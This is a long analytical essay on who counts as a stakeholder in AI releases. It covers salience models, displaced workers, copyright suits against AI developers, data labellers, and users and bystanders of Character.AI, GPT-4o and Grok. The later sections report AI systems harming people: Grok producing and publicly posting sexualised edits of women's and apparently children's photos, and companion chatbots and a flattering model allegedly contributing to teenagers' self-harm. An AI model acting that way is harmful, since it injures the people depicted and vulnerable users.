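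Miller's model connects 16 kinds of actor in AI projects with 22 such forums. In Miller's survey in the United States and Germany, more than 80% of the public thought AI development should be fair and sustainable. Respondents regarded governments and the organisations developing AI as most accountable for this. Miller has not tested the model on real projects, so it offers little evidence about which forums work. But it does show that a developer's own complaints office falls short, because if the office wrongly dismisses the tenant, she can ask it to reconsider but can't impose any consequence on it.

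### Harm as a fourth attribute

In *Stakeholder roles in artificial intelligence projects*, another 2022 paper, Miller added harm as a fourth attribute alongside power, legitimacy and urgency. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, and the engineering university IIT Madras adopt all four in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, which defines harm as how badly a project could affect a stakeholder's interests. Miller's categories of harm include death, psychological injury, the loss of privacy, money or a job, and damage to reputations or the environment.

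The Indian paper applies the attributes to software that predicts whether people awaiting trial will commit crimes. The prisoners could suffer direct harm and have an urgent claim, so civil society groups that can represent them are important stakeholders. Judicial officers have legitimacy because they make the final decision, and experts in algorithmic prediction have it because they can best assess whether the software's output is valid. Politicians and officials have power and may also be legitimate representatives of marginalised groups.

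The paper's other example is software that would help general pathologists diagnose cancer, since India has too few cancer specialists for its patients. Doctors and data scientists have power because they can run and monitor the system, and legitimacy because of their expertise. The pathologists who would use it also have both. The paper includes patients as stakeholders because a wrong result could kill them.

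These examples treat officials and experts as legitimate in their own right, but not prisoners and patients. This is probably because the paper defines legitimacy as a form of influence that seems justifiable even to the people it affects. A prisoner has no influence over the software, so there is no influence to justify. Under Phillips's definition, he could have normative legitimacy without any influence.

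The harm attribute partly makes up for this. It gives the prisoners a second attribute besides urgency, and according to the paper, two are enough to make a stakeholder important. For the patients, the paper mentions only harm, although their need for a correct diagnosis is plainly urgent too. But Miller's categories include financial loss, so the owner of the bankrupt transcription company also suffers harm, as does a shareholder when a delay lowers the share price. The attribute can therefore be used to identify people with something to lose, but not to determine what the developer owes them.

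The Indian paper admits that its classifications are subjective and that project managers or government departments have the authority to make them. It suggests that legislation could define who is a legitimate stakeholder, which would at least take that decision away from the developer.

The paper decides when people should take part by ranking urgency first, expertise second and power last. This ranking no longer includes legitimacy. The paper leaves most technical development to experts and consults other people mainly at the beginning and end, except when non-experts have crucial information about data preparation, where many biases enter. For instance, a former prisoner might know that a missed court date in the records often means the person missed a bus.

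### Supply chains without legitimacy

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) drops legitimacy from the salience model and keeps power and urgency, because norms for AI supply chains are not yet settled. In these supply chains, one company may provide the data, another the model and a third the product that people use, and no legal or social process yet establishes whose claims are legitimate.

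They also classify what can happen about a harm. If a screening model rejects the tenant because it has confused her with a debtor of the same name, the possible responses are:

- **Recourse**, which stops the harm. The landlord might agree to ignore her score.
- **Repair**, which corrects it. The company that supplied the data might separate the two women's records and have the model assess her again.
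- **Reparation**, which compensates her. Somebody might pay for the weeks she spent in a hotel.
- **Prevention**, which reduces the harm before it occurs. The developer might test the model on people with common names before launch.

This is useful for a release decision because the tenant may need more than one of these responses, and different companies may have to provide them, so each can blame another. Hopkins and colleagues use a health-care supply chain to show how power affects the outcome in three simplified markets: one where a single company controls successive stages of the chain, one where control is concentrated across companies at the same stage, and one where companies compete openly.

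Yet the question of legitimacy remains. Hopkins and colleagues identify stakeholders partly by the claims that parties can "reasonably" make on one another, and deciding which claims are reasonable is much the same as deciding which are legitimate. Reparation also requires this judgment, because somebody has to decide that the tenant deserves money for her hotel, and which company owes it, before anyone pays. Power can explain why a large hospital gets compensation and a patient doesn't, but not whether the patient should have received it.

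### Legitimacy as the only test

*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, by Ajmani, Houtti, Baumer and Chancellor, by contrast, tries using legitimacy as the only criterion. It starts from Value-Sensitive Design, a method of building technology around human values. In that method, a stakeholder is anyone who interacts with a system or could be affected by it, and designers should value every stakeholder's perspective.

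Ajmani and colleagues test this definition on software that predicts reoffending for judges. If the software overestimates the risk, more people may go to prison and the owner of a for-profit prison may earn more. The definition therefore counts the owner as a stakeholder, which Ajmani and colleagues find absurd. They also imagine a "divine alien legislator", whom the people of Earth have properly elected to make policy for them. The alien lives light years away, never uses the software and can't feel its effects, so the definition leaves out someone whose view ought to count.

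Following Phillips, they instead test whether the system has a moral or contractual obligation to the person. They say the salience model expands on this idea, although Mitchell and colleagues' definition of legitimacy comes from Suchman and doesn't mention obligation. In the two arguments below, P is the person under discussion.

| Step | Prison owner | Legislator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Given | P owns a for-profit prison | P is the divine alien legislator |
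| 2. Definition | P is a legitimate stakeholder if, and only if, the system has a moral or contractual obligation to P | The same |
| 3. Implication | Designers should value P's perspective if, and only if, P is a legitimate stakeholder | The same |
| 4. Given | The system has no obligation to P | The people legitimately elected P to make policy |
| 5. From steps 2 and 4 | P is not a legitimate stakeholder | P is a legitimate stakeholder |
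| 6. From steps 3 and 5 | Designers should not value P's perspective | Designers should value P's perspective |

Ajmani and colleagues recommend checking whether an argument is valid, meaning its conclusion follows from its premises, and whether it is sound, meaning it is valid and its premises are true. The argument about the prison owner is valid, but step 4 assumes the point in dispute, so someone who thinks designers owe the owner a hearing would reject that step.

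Ajmani and colleagues do give reasons for step 4. The owner is not a paying client, and he is owed only the basic duties owed to everyone, such as the protection of human rights. But a definition that includes contracts can let people buy legitimacy. If the owner's company bought a licence for the software, the supplier would have a contractual obligation to him, so he would pass the test and designers would have to value the perspective they set out to exclude.

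The legislator's argument has a gap between steps 4 and 5. Step 2 requires an obligation to the legislator, but step 4 mentions only an election. The argument needs another premise to connect the two, perhaps that anyone who builds software for the courts has an obligation to elected lawmakers. That is plausible, since developers have to obey the law. But they may owe that obedience to the public, in which case the public would be the legitimate stakeholder and the alien would speak for it.

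The argument probably seems convincing because it uses "legitimate" in two senses. An election makes someone's authority legitimate in roughly Suchman's sense, because people accept that it is proper for that person to decide. In Step 2, "legitimate" describes someone the system owes something. The alien also has complete power to decide whether anyone may use the software, so the example doesn't show what legitimacy could achieve without power.

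It is odd to say that software has obligations. When a court uses software in a defendant's case, the court owes the defendant a fair hearing, and the developer owes the court a working product. A developer could therefore argue that the defendant is the court's responsibility and has no claim on the developer.

The defendant is a harder case for the definition than the prison owner. If basic duties to everyone don't count, the definition may exclude him too, because his claims to liberty and equal treatment are basic human rights. Ajmani and colleagues don't apply the obligation test to him. When they discuss a previously convicted person from a racial minority, they return to the original definition, which includes him because the software affects him. They then use critical race theory, a body of thought about racism in institutions, to justify giving priority to people from marginalised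 communities.

One small change that would help is to count basic duties whenever the system puts them at risk. The software can take away the defendant's freedom, while the prison owner can lose only income he had no right to. Designers could still ask the owner for facts about prisons without giving his profits any weight.

### The defendant and the prison owner under each test

The changes to the salience model have different effects on the two people whose interests conflict most sharply in this example.

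| Test | Defendant | Prison owner |
|---|---|---|
| The 1997 model | Has urgency, and legitimacy if managers recognise his claim | Has power if he is a large customer, and legitimacy if managers regard his profits as a proper interest |
| Harm added | Has harm and urgency even if managers think little of defendants | Has harm too if lost income counts |
| Power and urgency only | Has urgency | Has power if he is a large customer, and urgency if he has a deadline |
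| Legitimacy only, as an obligation | Passes if basic rights count | Passes if he has a contract |

Adding harm as a criterion helps the defendant most, because his claim no longer depends entirely on what managers think of him. But it also makes the list of stakeholders much longer, including people who could lose only money. To tell them apart, a developer would need to consider what kind of harm each of them faces and whether it has a duty to prevent that harm.

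Using only power and urgency avoids claiming a consensus that doesn't exist. It may also describe quite accurately which companies in a supply chain will get a remedy. But it gives a developer no reason to prioritize the defendant over the owner, and could easily put the owner first.

If legitimacy is the only test, neither money nor a deadline can improve a party's position by itself, as long as the test ignores obligations that the party has bought. The test can't rank two people who both pass, so the developer would still need something like severity to decide between them. The outcome also depends on what counts as an obligation, and the developer has an interest in how that is defined. For example, a company that sells risk scores to courts will spend less if it counts only its contract with the court as an obligation than if it also recognizes a duty to the defendant.

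## Claims of workers and creators

Most workers and creators who object to an AI release have money at stake. A translator loses clients, an illustrator loses commissions, and someone who reads violent text all day to help train a chatbot not to produce it may earn less than two dollars an hour. Losing money doesn't by itself show that the developer owes them anything.

### Harming someone and wronging them

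In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a man who had opened a rival school and forced them to cut their fees. The court accepted that they had lost money but gave them no remedy. The rival had harmed them by setting back their interests, but he hadn't wronged them, because he had violated none of their rights. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made this distinction central to his theory of criminal law in *Harm to Others* (1984).

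John Stuart Mill explained in *On Liberty* (1859) why societies allow such losses. Whoever wins a contract or a competitive examination gains from somebody else's disappointment, and society protects the losers only against force, fraud and treachery. Most people can accept this because they gain from competition as customers far more often than it ruins them. The justification is weaker for someone who bears the loss and receives little of the gain, which is one reason for unemployment pay.

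A developer can also wrong people without harming them. If it copies a novel without permission, it may wrong the novelist even if its chatbot recommends her book and her sales go up. So the size of a loss is a poor guide to whether the developer has wronged anyone.

### The evidence on jobs

The best-known evidence that people are losing work to AI comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. In the August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, the gap had widened to 19%.

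Even so, the researchers found no economy-wide displacement. Employment of young people fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps people do their tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

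Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no similar trouble in the US government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase that summer.

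Both findings could be right, because a graduate who wanted a software job but works in a café is missing from software payrolls without being unemployed. French data also suggest that the change has begun with hiring. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

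SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and three times as many credited AI with a promotion. But the question about job loss misses people who were never hired, the group for whom the payroll data show the clearest change.

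The typical person harmed so far is therefore probably a graduate who applies for jobs and hears nothing. Neither she nor anyone else can tell whether AI is the reason, because there is no record of which graduates firms would otherwise have hired. She is a statistical victim, like the people who will appear in fake sexual pictures, but she may never find out that she was harmed.

The losses could grow much larger. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. An executive who believes that can't call the harm unforeseeable when deciding whether to launch.

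### Whether displaced workers have been wronged

The case against a displaced worker's claim closely resembles the rival schoolmaster's defence. A translator has no right to her clients' continued custom, and the developer hasn't taken anything that belonged to her. Usually an employer or client, not the developer, decided to stop using her. If losing work to a cheaper method were enough to wrong someone, the makers of washing machines would have wronged laundresses.

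One reply is that AI displaces people on a different scale. A million losses that wrong nobody don't add up to a wrong, but scale can undermine the reason for tolerating them, which is that displaced workers can find other work. A laundress could look for work in a shop or a factory. A translator can't reasonably be told to find something else if one general-purpose system takes over translation, bookkeeping and most of the other work she might retrain for. She then has a strong claim to support, though it is less clear that the developer owes it, because employers and consumers also gain from the change.

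The speed of change gives workers a better argument for a claim on the developer. People choose degrees and take out mortgages on the assumption that their work will last for some time, so sudden change harms even those who planned sensibly. The law already gives some workers time to adjust. Large American employers, for example, must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A freelance translator gets no such notice, but a developer that has spent six months testing a much better translation system could warn her without cancelling the launch.

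Many people feel most strongly about the use of workers' own output to train systems that replace them. Suppose a call centre records its best agent for three years, licenses the recordings to a developer, and then dismisses her because the system trained on them can do her job. She contributed to the product, so she has a claim under Phillips's fairness principle that the transcription company's owner lacks.

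The developer could answer that the employer owned the recordings and had paid for the work, and that older workers have always trained their successors. But the agent agreed to answer customers' questions for a wage, and she might have asked for much more, or refused, if she had known what else the recordings were for. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* treats this kind of knowledge as a first step, because people need to be informed before they can consent, and to consent before they can have any real say in how a system turns out. A broad clause in an employment contract or a website's terms of service does little to meet these conditions.

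The agent may well have been wronged, but mainly because others used her work without proper consent or payment. She would have that complaint even if she had kept her job. The graduate whom the call centre never hires has contributed nothing to the training data, though her loss may be greater than the agent's. The argument from workers' output can't justify protecting everyone who loses work, because the people whose output was used are not the same group as the people who lose work.

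Mill's exception for fraud can also apply today. If a developer exaggerates what its system can do, and an employer dismisses thirty people because of the sales demonstration, those people have lost their jobs because of a false claim, which is much closer to a wrong than losing them because a competing product was better.

### Release decisions and public policy

Even where displaced workers have a good claim, holding back a product is often a poor way to meet it. A translation system that deprives a translator of income may also let a patient understand a doctor, and withholding it to protect the translator would deny it to the patient. Rivals may launch something similar the next month. No single launch caused the 19% gap among young workers, so it is hard to say which one a company should have delayed.

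Governments, unlike developers, can tax the gains from AI, extend unemployment pay or subsidise a first job, and they can help a graduate without having to prove that AI kept her out of work. They also have more authority than a company's executives to decide which occupations deserve protection from change. Public policy is therefore the better way to address most claims about lost jobs.

A developer shouldn't ignore workers on the grounds that they can look to the government for help. It usually knows what a system can do before the government does, so it can publish its test results early and give people time to prepare. A staged release might also let a government see which jobs are disappearing before they are all lost. And a company that tells workers to look to the government for help shouldn't lobby against the taxes that would fund it.

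In the salience model, a dismissed translator's claim is urgent. Managers who agree with the Gloucester court will consider it illegitimate and treat her as a demanding stakeholder, while those who accept the argument from speed will consider it legitimate and treat her as a dependent one. She gains power only if a union or a legislature takes up her case. The graduate is a non-stakeholder until she makes a claim, and she may never make one if she blames her CV.

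### What the courts did for creators

An illustrator whose pictures trained an image generator has two complaints. The product competes with her, which on its own is no different from one school competing with another. But the developer also copied her pictures without asking.

The best case for her is that developers want this material because people like her made it well. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic valued the authors' books for their good writing and could have trained its models without them by spending more on, for example, staff writers. The authors therefore saved the company money and received nothing for it.

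On the other hand, every illustrator learned from other people's pictures without paying for each one, and nobody owns a style. Getting permission may also be impractical at the scale that training requires. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) points to evidence that the cost and logistics of a licensing market could be prohibitive, and questions whether one would encourage creativity anyway.

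American copyright law handles this dispute through fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz* in June 2025. Two days later, in the same court's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on thirteen authors' suit against Meta over its Llama models. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports how *Bartz* ended. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) then gave the ruling of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, which concerned a legal search tool that had learned from the publisher's case summaries.

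| Decision | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books Anthropic had bought. Keeping a library of pirated copies was not. | Whether a chatbot's answers could infringe, since the authors didn't allege that Claude had given users copies of their work |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Meta won against these thirteen authors, who had offered no evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. | Whether Meta's training was lawful in general, and claims about how it had downloaded the books |
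| Anthropic settlement, July 2026 | Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 pirated books. | Whether training on books without permission is lawful |
| *ROSS*, September 2026 | Thomson Reuters' summaries have copyright protection, and a would-be direct competitor's use of them was not fair. | Whether training generative AI is fair use, since ROSS's tool only retrieved passages from existing judgments |

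Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether competition from AI is merely a harm to writers or also something copyright law can prevent. Alsup compared it to competition from schoolchildren who have been taught to write well, which the law doesn't prevent. Chhabria thought this a bad analogy, because one person with a chatbot can produce countless competing books with little effort. In his view, training on protected works will be illegal in many circumstances, since it can destroy the market that gives people a reason to write.

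Chhabria's argument still requires copying. Suppose two novelists write similar spy stories and both lose half their readers to AI-written ones, but the developer trained on only one novelist's books. Both have suffered the same harm, but only the novelist whose books were copied could sue for copyright infringement. The flood of cheap AI-written novels makes that copying more serious, but it isn't grounds for a claim by itself.

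Even a winning claim might not affect a launch much. Chhabria noted that a developer that loses on fair use will often have to pay for a licence, and must stop only if it can't or won't pay. He also dismissed the idea that such rulings would halt the technology, because companies expect to make billions or even trillions of dollars from it. This helps an author who wants payment more than an illustrator who never wanted her work in the system at any price.

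The *Bartz* settlement shows how quickly the standing of a claim can change. Anthropic began downloading pirated books in 2021, and three authors sued in 2024. Alsup's ruling that fair use didn't excuse the pirated library gave the claim legal support. The potential damages also gave it power, since American law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, which comes to more than $70 billion for 482,000 books. Anthropic agreed to settle within a few months.

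The authors gained legitimacy and power from the same ruling, so nobody can tell from this case whether Anthropic's managers responded to being in the wrong or to the cost. The comparison with the authors' objection to training is suggestive. Alsup ruled against them on that, and the settlement pays them nothing for training in itself. The Authors Guild called his ruling a mixed decision.

Payment also depended on legal rules that have little to do with the moral claim. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. A novelist who had never registered her book could find it in the same pirate library and receive nothing. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books by then, which suggests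 that most of those eligible thought $3,000 was worth claiming.

The *ROSS* ruling helped a claimant that already had plenty of power. Thomson Reuters is a large publisher, and ROSS was a start-up founded by three students. But the ruling may still matter to individual creators because it is the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the court's reasoning applies beyond search tools (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance, which also speaks for writers, says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice, so a developer can't assume that all creators want the same thing.

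The authors in *Bartz* were definitive stakeholders during the litigation. An illustrator with no lawsuit is a dependent stakeholder if managers accept that copying her work was improper, but a demanding stakeholder if they think a machine may learn from pictures as freely as a student does.

### People who label data and review harmful content

ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to produce its training material, and LegalEase delivered about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. The drafters matched legal questions with passages from judgments and marked each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. AI developers buy a lot of similar labelling, and some of it is much harder for workers to bear.

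In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported on Kenyan workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI so that software could learn to detect such text. *Time* found that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama gave a higher range, from $1.46 to $3.74. In May 2024 a group of 97 data workers in Nairobi said in an open letter to the American president that they watched murder and child abuse for more than eight hours a day, many of them for less than $2 an hour.

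The clearest medical evidence comes from a related job, content moderation. Former moderators who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama are suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya. In December 2024 their lawyers filed reports by a psychiatrist who had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. The claimants' side commissioned the reports, which don't show how many moderators stayed well. Because the reports cover social media work, they also can't establish how often labelling text for a chatbot makes people ill. Still, both jobs expose people to similar material for similar hours, so a developer has good reason to expect some of the same injuries.

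A labeller's claim is in one way the strongest of the three groups'. She worked on the product, so fairness entitles her to decent treatment, and the ordinary duty not to injure people also applies to her. The usual objection is that she accepted the job, perhaps because it paid better than anything else nearby. That objection is weak against a complaint about trauma, since few people can predict what months of such reading will do to them, and someone who badly needs the money can't easily leave when she finds out. It may succeed against a complaint about wages if she knew what the work involved.

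Developers can also reply that another company employs her. OpenAI told *Time* that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health provision. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes this as a familiar problem in computing, where so many people contribute to a result that blame shifts between them or disappears. But adding a second responsible company doesn't release the first, especially if the first chose the material, the price and the deadline. If the price OpenAI set was too low to cover counselling, OpenAI would still be responsible for that mistake after hiring Sama.

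Outsourcing weakens the claim more when the developer couldn't have known about the supplier's abuse. Suppose a supplier promises weekly counselling, shows an inspector the counsellor's office, and then cancels the sessions. The supplier is mostly to blame. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, a company that has neither caused nor contributed to a supplier's abuse should still try to prevent or reduce it, but needn't provide the remedy itself. A developer that never asked about counselling has a weaker excuse than one whose supplier deceived it.

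Companies have still faced legal claims over work they outsourced. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the moderators' cases to go ahead, without deciding whether Meta had wronged them. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators who had worked for its contractors, while denying wrongdoing. ROSS did not contest in its appeal that LegalEase's copying counted as its own. A publisher with good lawyers could thus hold the developer accountable for its contractor's actions, but people who work for contractors have found this much harder.

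Most labellers are dependent stakeholders, though managers who consider them Sama's responsibility may see no legitimacy in their claim and treat them as demanding stakeholders.

Labellers have usually already been injured by the time of a release decision, and cancelling the launch wouldn't undo the harm. It could even waste their work, because a filter they helped to build may protect the schoolteacher from fake sexual pictures. A demand for better filters can also mean more people looking at such pictures all day. A developer can make decent conditions a requirement for launch, as it does with safety tests. Before approving a release, executives would need evidence of what the labellers earned, what they had to look at and whether anyone treated those who fell ill. Suppliers would then have a reason to collect that evidence from the first day of the contract.

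## Claims of users, bystanders and neighbours

A developer can identify its data labellers through a supplier's payroll, but it has no list of the people its product will affect after launch. Some are children who give a false date of birth to use it. Others never use it, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads or a family living near the turbines that power the model. Newspapers reported claims by people like these in five recent cases, and only some of the claims led to a change in a product.

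### Children who use companion chatbots

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after sexualised conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that, on the day she filed, the company introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations.

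In December 2024, two Texas families sued Character.AI and asked a court to take its app offline until the company could show that it had fixed the dangers. Almost a year later, the company made a narrower change, ending open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, partly in response to questions from regulators (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). About a tenth of its 20 million users were minors (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits without admitting liability. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the terms as undisclosed.

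A.F. (2025), one of the Texas mothers, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F* that her son had downloaded the app in 2023, when Apple's store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. He became paranoid, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm, and for months his parents didn't know why. Nobody was pressing a claim during that time, so no manager could have noticed one. In the salience model, the boy was at most a discretionary stakeholder, a customer with legitimate interests but no urgency. The family became dependent stakeholders when his mother found the messages. By October 2025, lawsuits and regulators had given families like hers enough power to be definitive stakeholders.

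The company's main answer to the family's claim was that the son had consented. A.F. testified that the company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100, and that it forced the family into private arbitration. The parents replied that a clause buried in the terms of service can't bind children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). Whatever the contract's legal status, the moral case for holding a 15-year-old to it is very weak, because he had no way of knowing what the chatbots would do to him and so couldn't have judged what he was giving up.

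Parental responsibility is a better argument, because parents decide what goes on a child's phone and a developer can't supervise a child at home. But A.F. had set screen-time limits and parental controls and had kept her son off social media. A careful parent would take a 12+ rating to mean that a 15-year-old can use the app, so the company can't put much of the blame on parents who relied on it. The company would have a stronger case against a parent who had read the messages and done nothing.

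Some minors had the opposite complaint and wanted their chatbots back. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reports that the company told them "We are deeply sorry" and had consulted teenagers through a non-profit about how to break the news. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethicist warns that children who lost a companion too quickly might harm themselves. Even Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, raised a similar worry. A child may be entitled both to protection from a product and to a careful way out of it. The company gave users four weeks, with a daily limit that started at two hours and then shrank.

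### The sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, only partly because of the lawsuits. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, litigation and regulation. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company was still using up its cash.

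In the United States, bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company, but state authorities can still enforce the law. Users therefore needed a guardian more than before, and they also had a new grievance, because their conversations were among the assets for sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and the buyer would not have had to honour deletion requests.

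The dispute was again about consent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale depended on moving the chats without asking users a second time. The company said its privacy policy already allowed this, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general pointed to a line in the company's policy telling users that it did not sell personal information for money. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may not have had the right even to collect some of the data. Even an adult who read the policy probably didn't expect an unknown investor to acquire what she had told a "therapist" character about her eating disorder.

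The judge made the company name the first bidder's backer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The company later said that this bidder had won with more than $32 million and would not receive any accounts or data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The attorneys general had asked for children's chats to be excluded from the sale, though the company may have intended to exclude them anyway.

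The exclusion depends on the accuracy of the company's age records. The states argued in an earlier notice to the court, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), that poor age checks had probably led the company to record many minors as adults. Those children's chats would go to the buyer with everyone else's. The states also warned that a buyer could reverse the limit on under-18s, because it is voluntary. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

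### Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a ChatGPT model with a warm, people-pleasing style. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI removed it when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and that users protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work elsewhere and preferred how GPT-4o talked.

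On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, ending a six-month reprieve. Users planned demonstrations outside its offices, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking public promises, including one of "plenty of notice". OpenAI went ahead. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), it said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. Those users probably number in the hundreds of thousands, but they are a small part of OpenAI's business.

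In August the protesters had an urgent claim, a contract with the company and enough subscriptions between them to worry its managers, so they were definitive stakeholders for about a week. By February the remaining users felt at least as strongly, but they were too few to have much power. Managers who accepted their claim as legitimate would have seen them as dependent stakeholders, and managers who thought it silly to mourn a piece of software would have seen them as demanding ones.

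The users' best argument is that OpenAI encouraged their attachment. It built an agreeable model and took monthly fees from people who came to rely on it. Anyone who encourages people to rely on something usually owes them some care when taking it away. A doctor who has prescribed a drug that causes dependence, for example, should reduce the dose gradually. But the patient has no right to the drug for life, particularly if it is dangerous.

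Other people say that GPT-4o was dangerous. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with it. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. If the parents are right, the warmth that some users want back was part of what harmed him. A right to keep the model would also reward developers for making people depend on a product, because that dependence could protect it from withdrawal.

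Attachment seems to support a claim to a careful ending, which OpenAI could have met with a longer notice period and help for people who were struggling. Two weeks' notice is short for someone who has talked to the same model every evening for a year. The families' claim doesn't seem to have caused GPT-4o's withdrawal. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed it to low usage. The company also kept the model available through its API at first, so other companies could still build products on it.

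### People shown in sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025 the social network X let its users edit any picture on the site with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Thousands replied to women's photographs with requests to undress the person shown, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

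On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature in public replies to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, including for subscribers. American attorneys general also demanded action from xAI, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month. In February, Reuters reporters could still get sexualised pictures from Grok.

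The women were dependent stakeholders from the first day, and they became definitive stakeholders within about two weeks because governments took their side. It helped that the harm was visible, as the oil in Alaska had been. Grok posted the images publicly, so any journalist could open the site and see them. People usually make such pictures in private and share them in group chats, where regulators can't count them.

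Hardly anyone disputed that the women were entitled to have this stopped, but people disagreed about who should be held responsible. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which puts the responsibility on the user. People normally think about tools this way. They don't blame a camera company for a voyeur's photographs, because the company sold an ordinary product and had no part in how he used it.

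xAI's position was closer to a locksmith's than to a camera company's. A shop that sells lockpicks doesn't know which doors its customers will open. A locksmith who opens a flat for a stranger does the job himself, on request, and can refuse if the stranger plainly doesn't live there. xAI's system received each request, made each picture and published it, and the company could have had it refuse requests to undress someone in a stranger's photograph. The misuse was also easy to predict, since people had been making fake nudes with other software for years.

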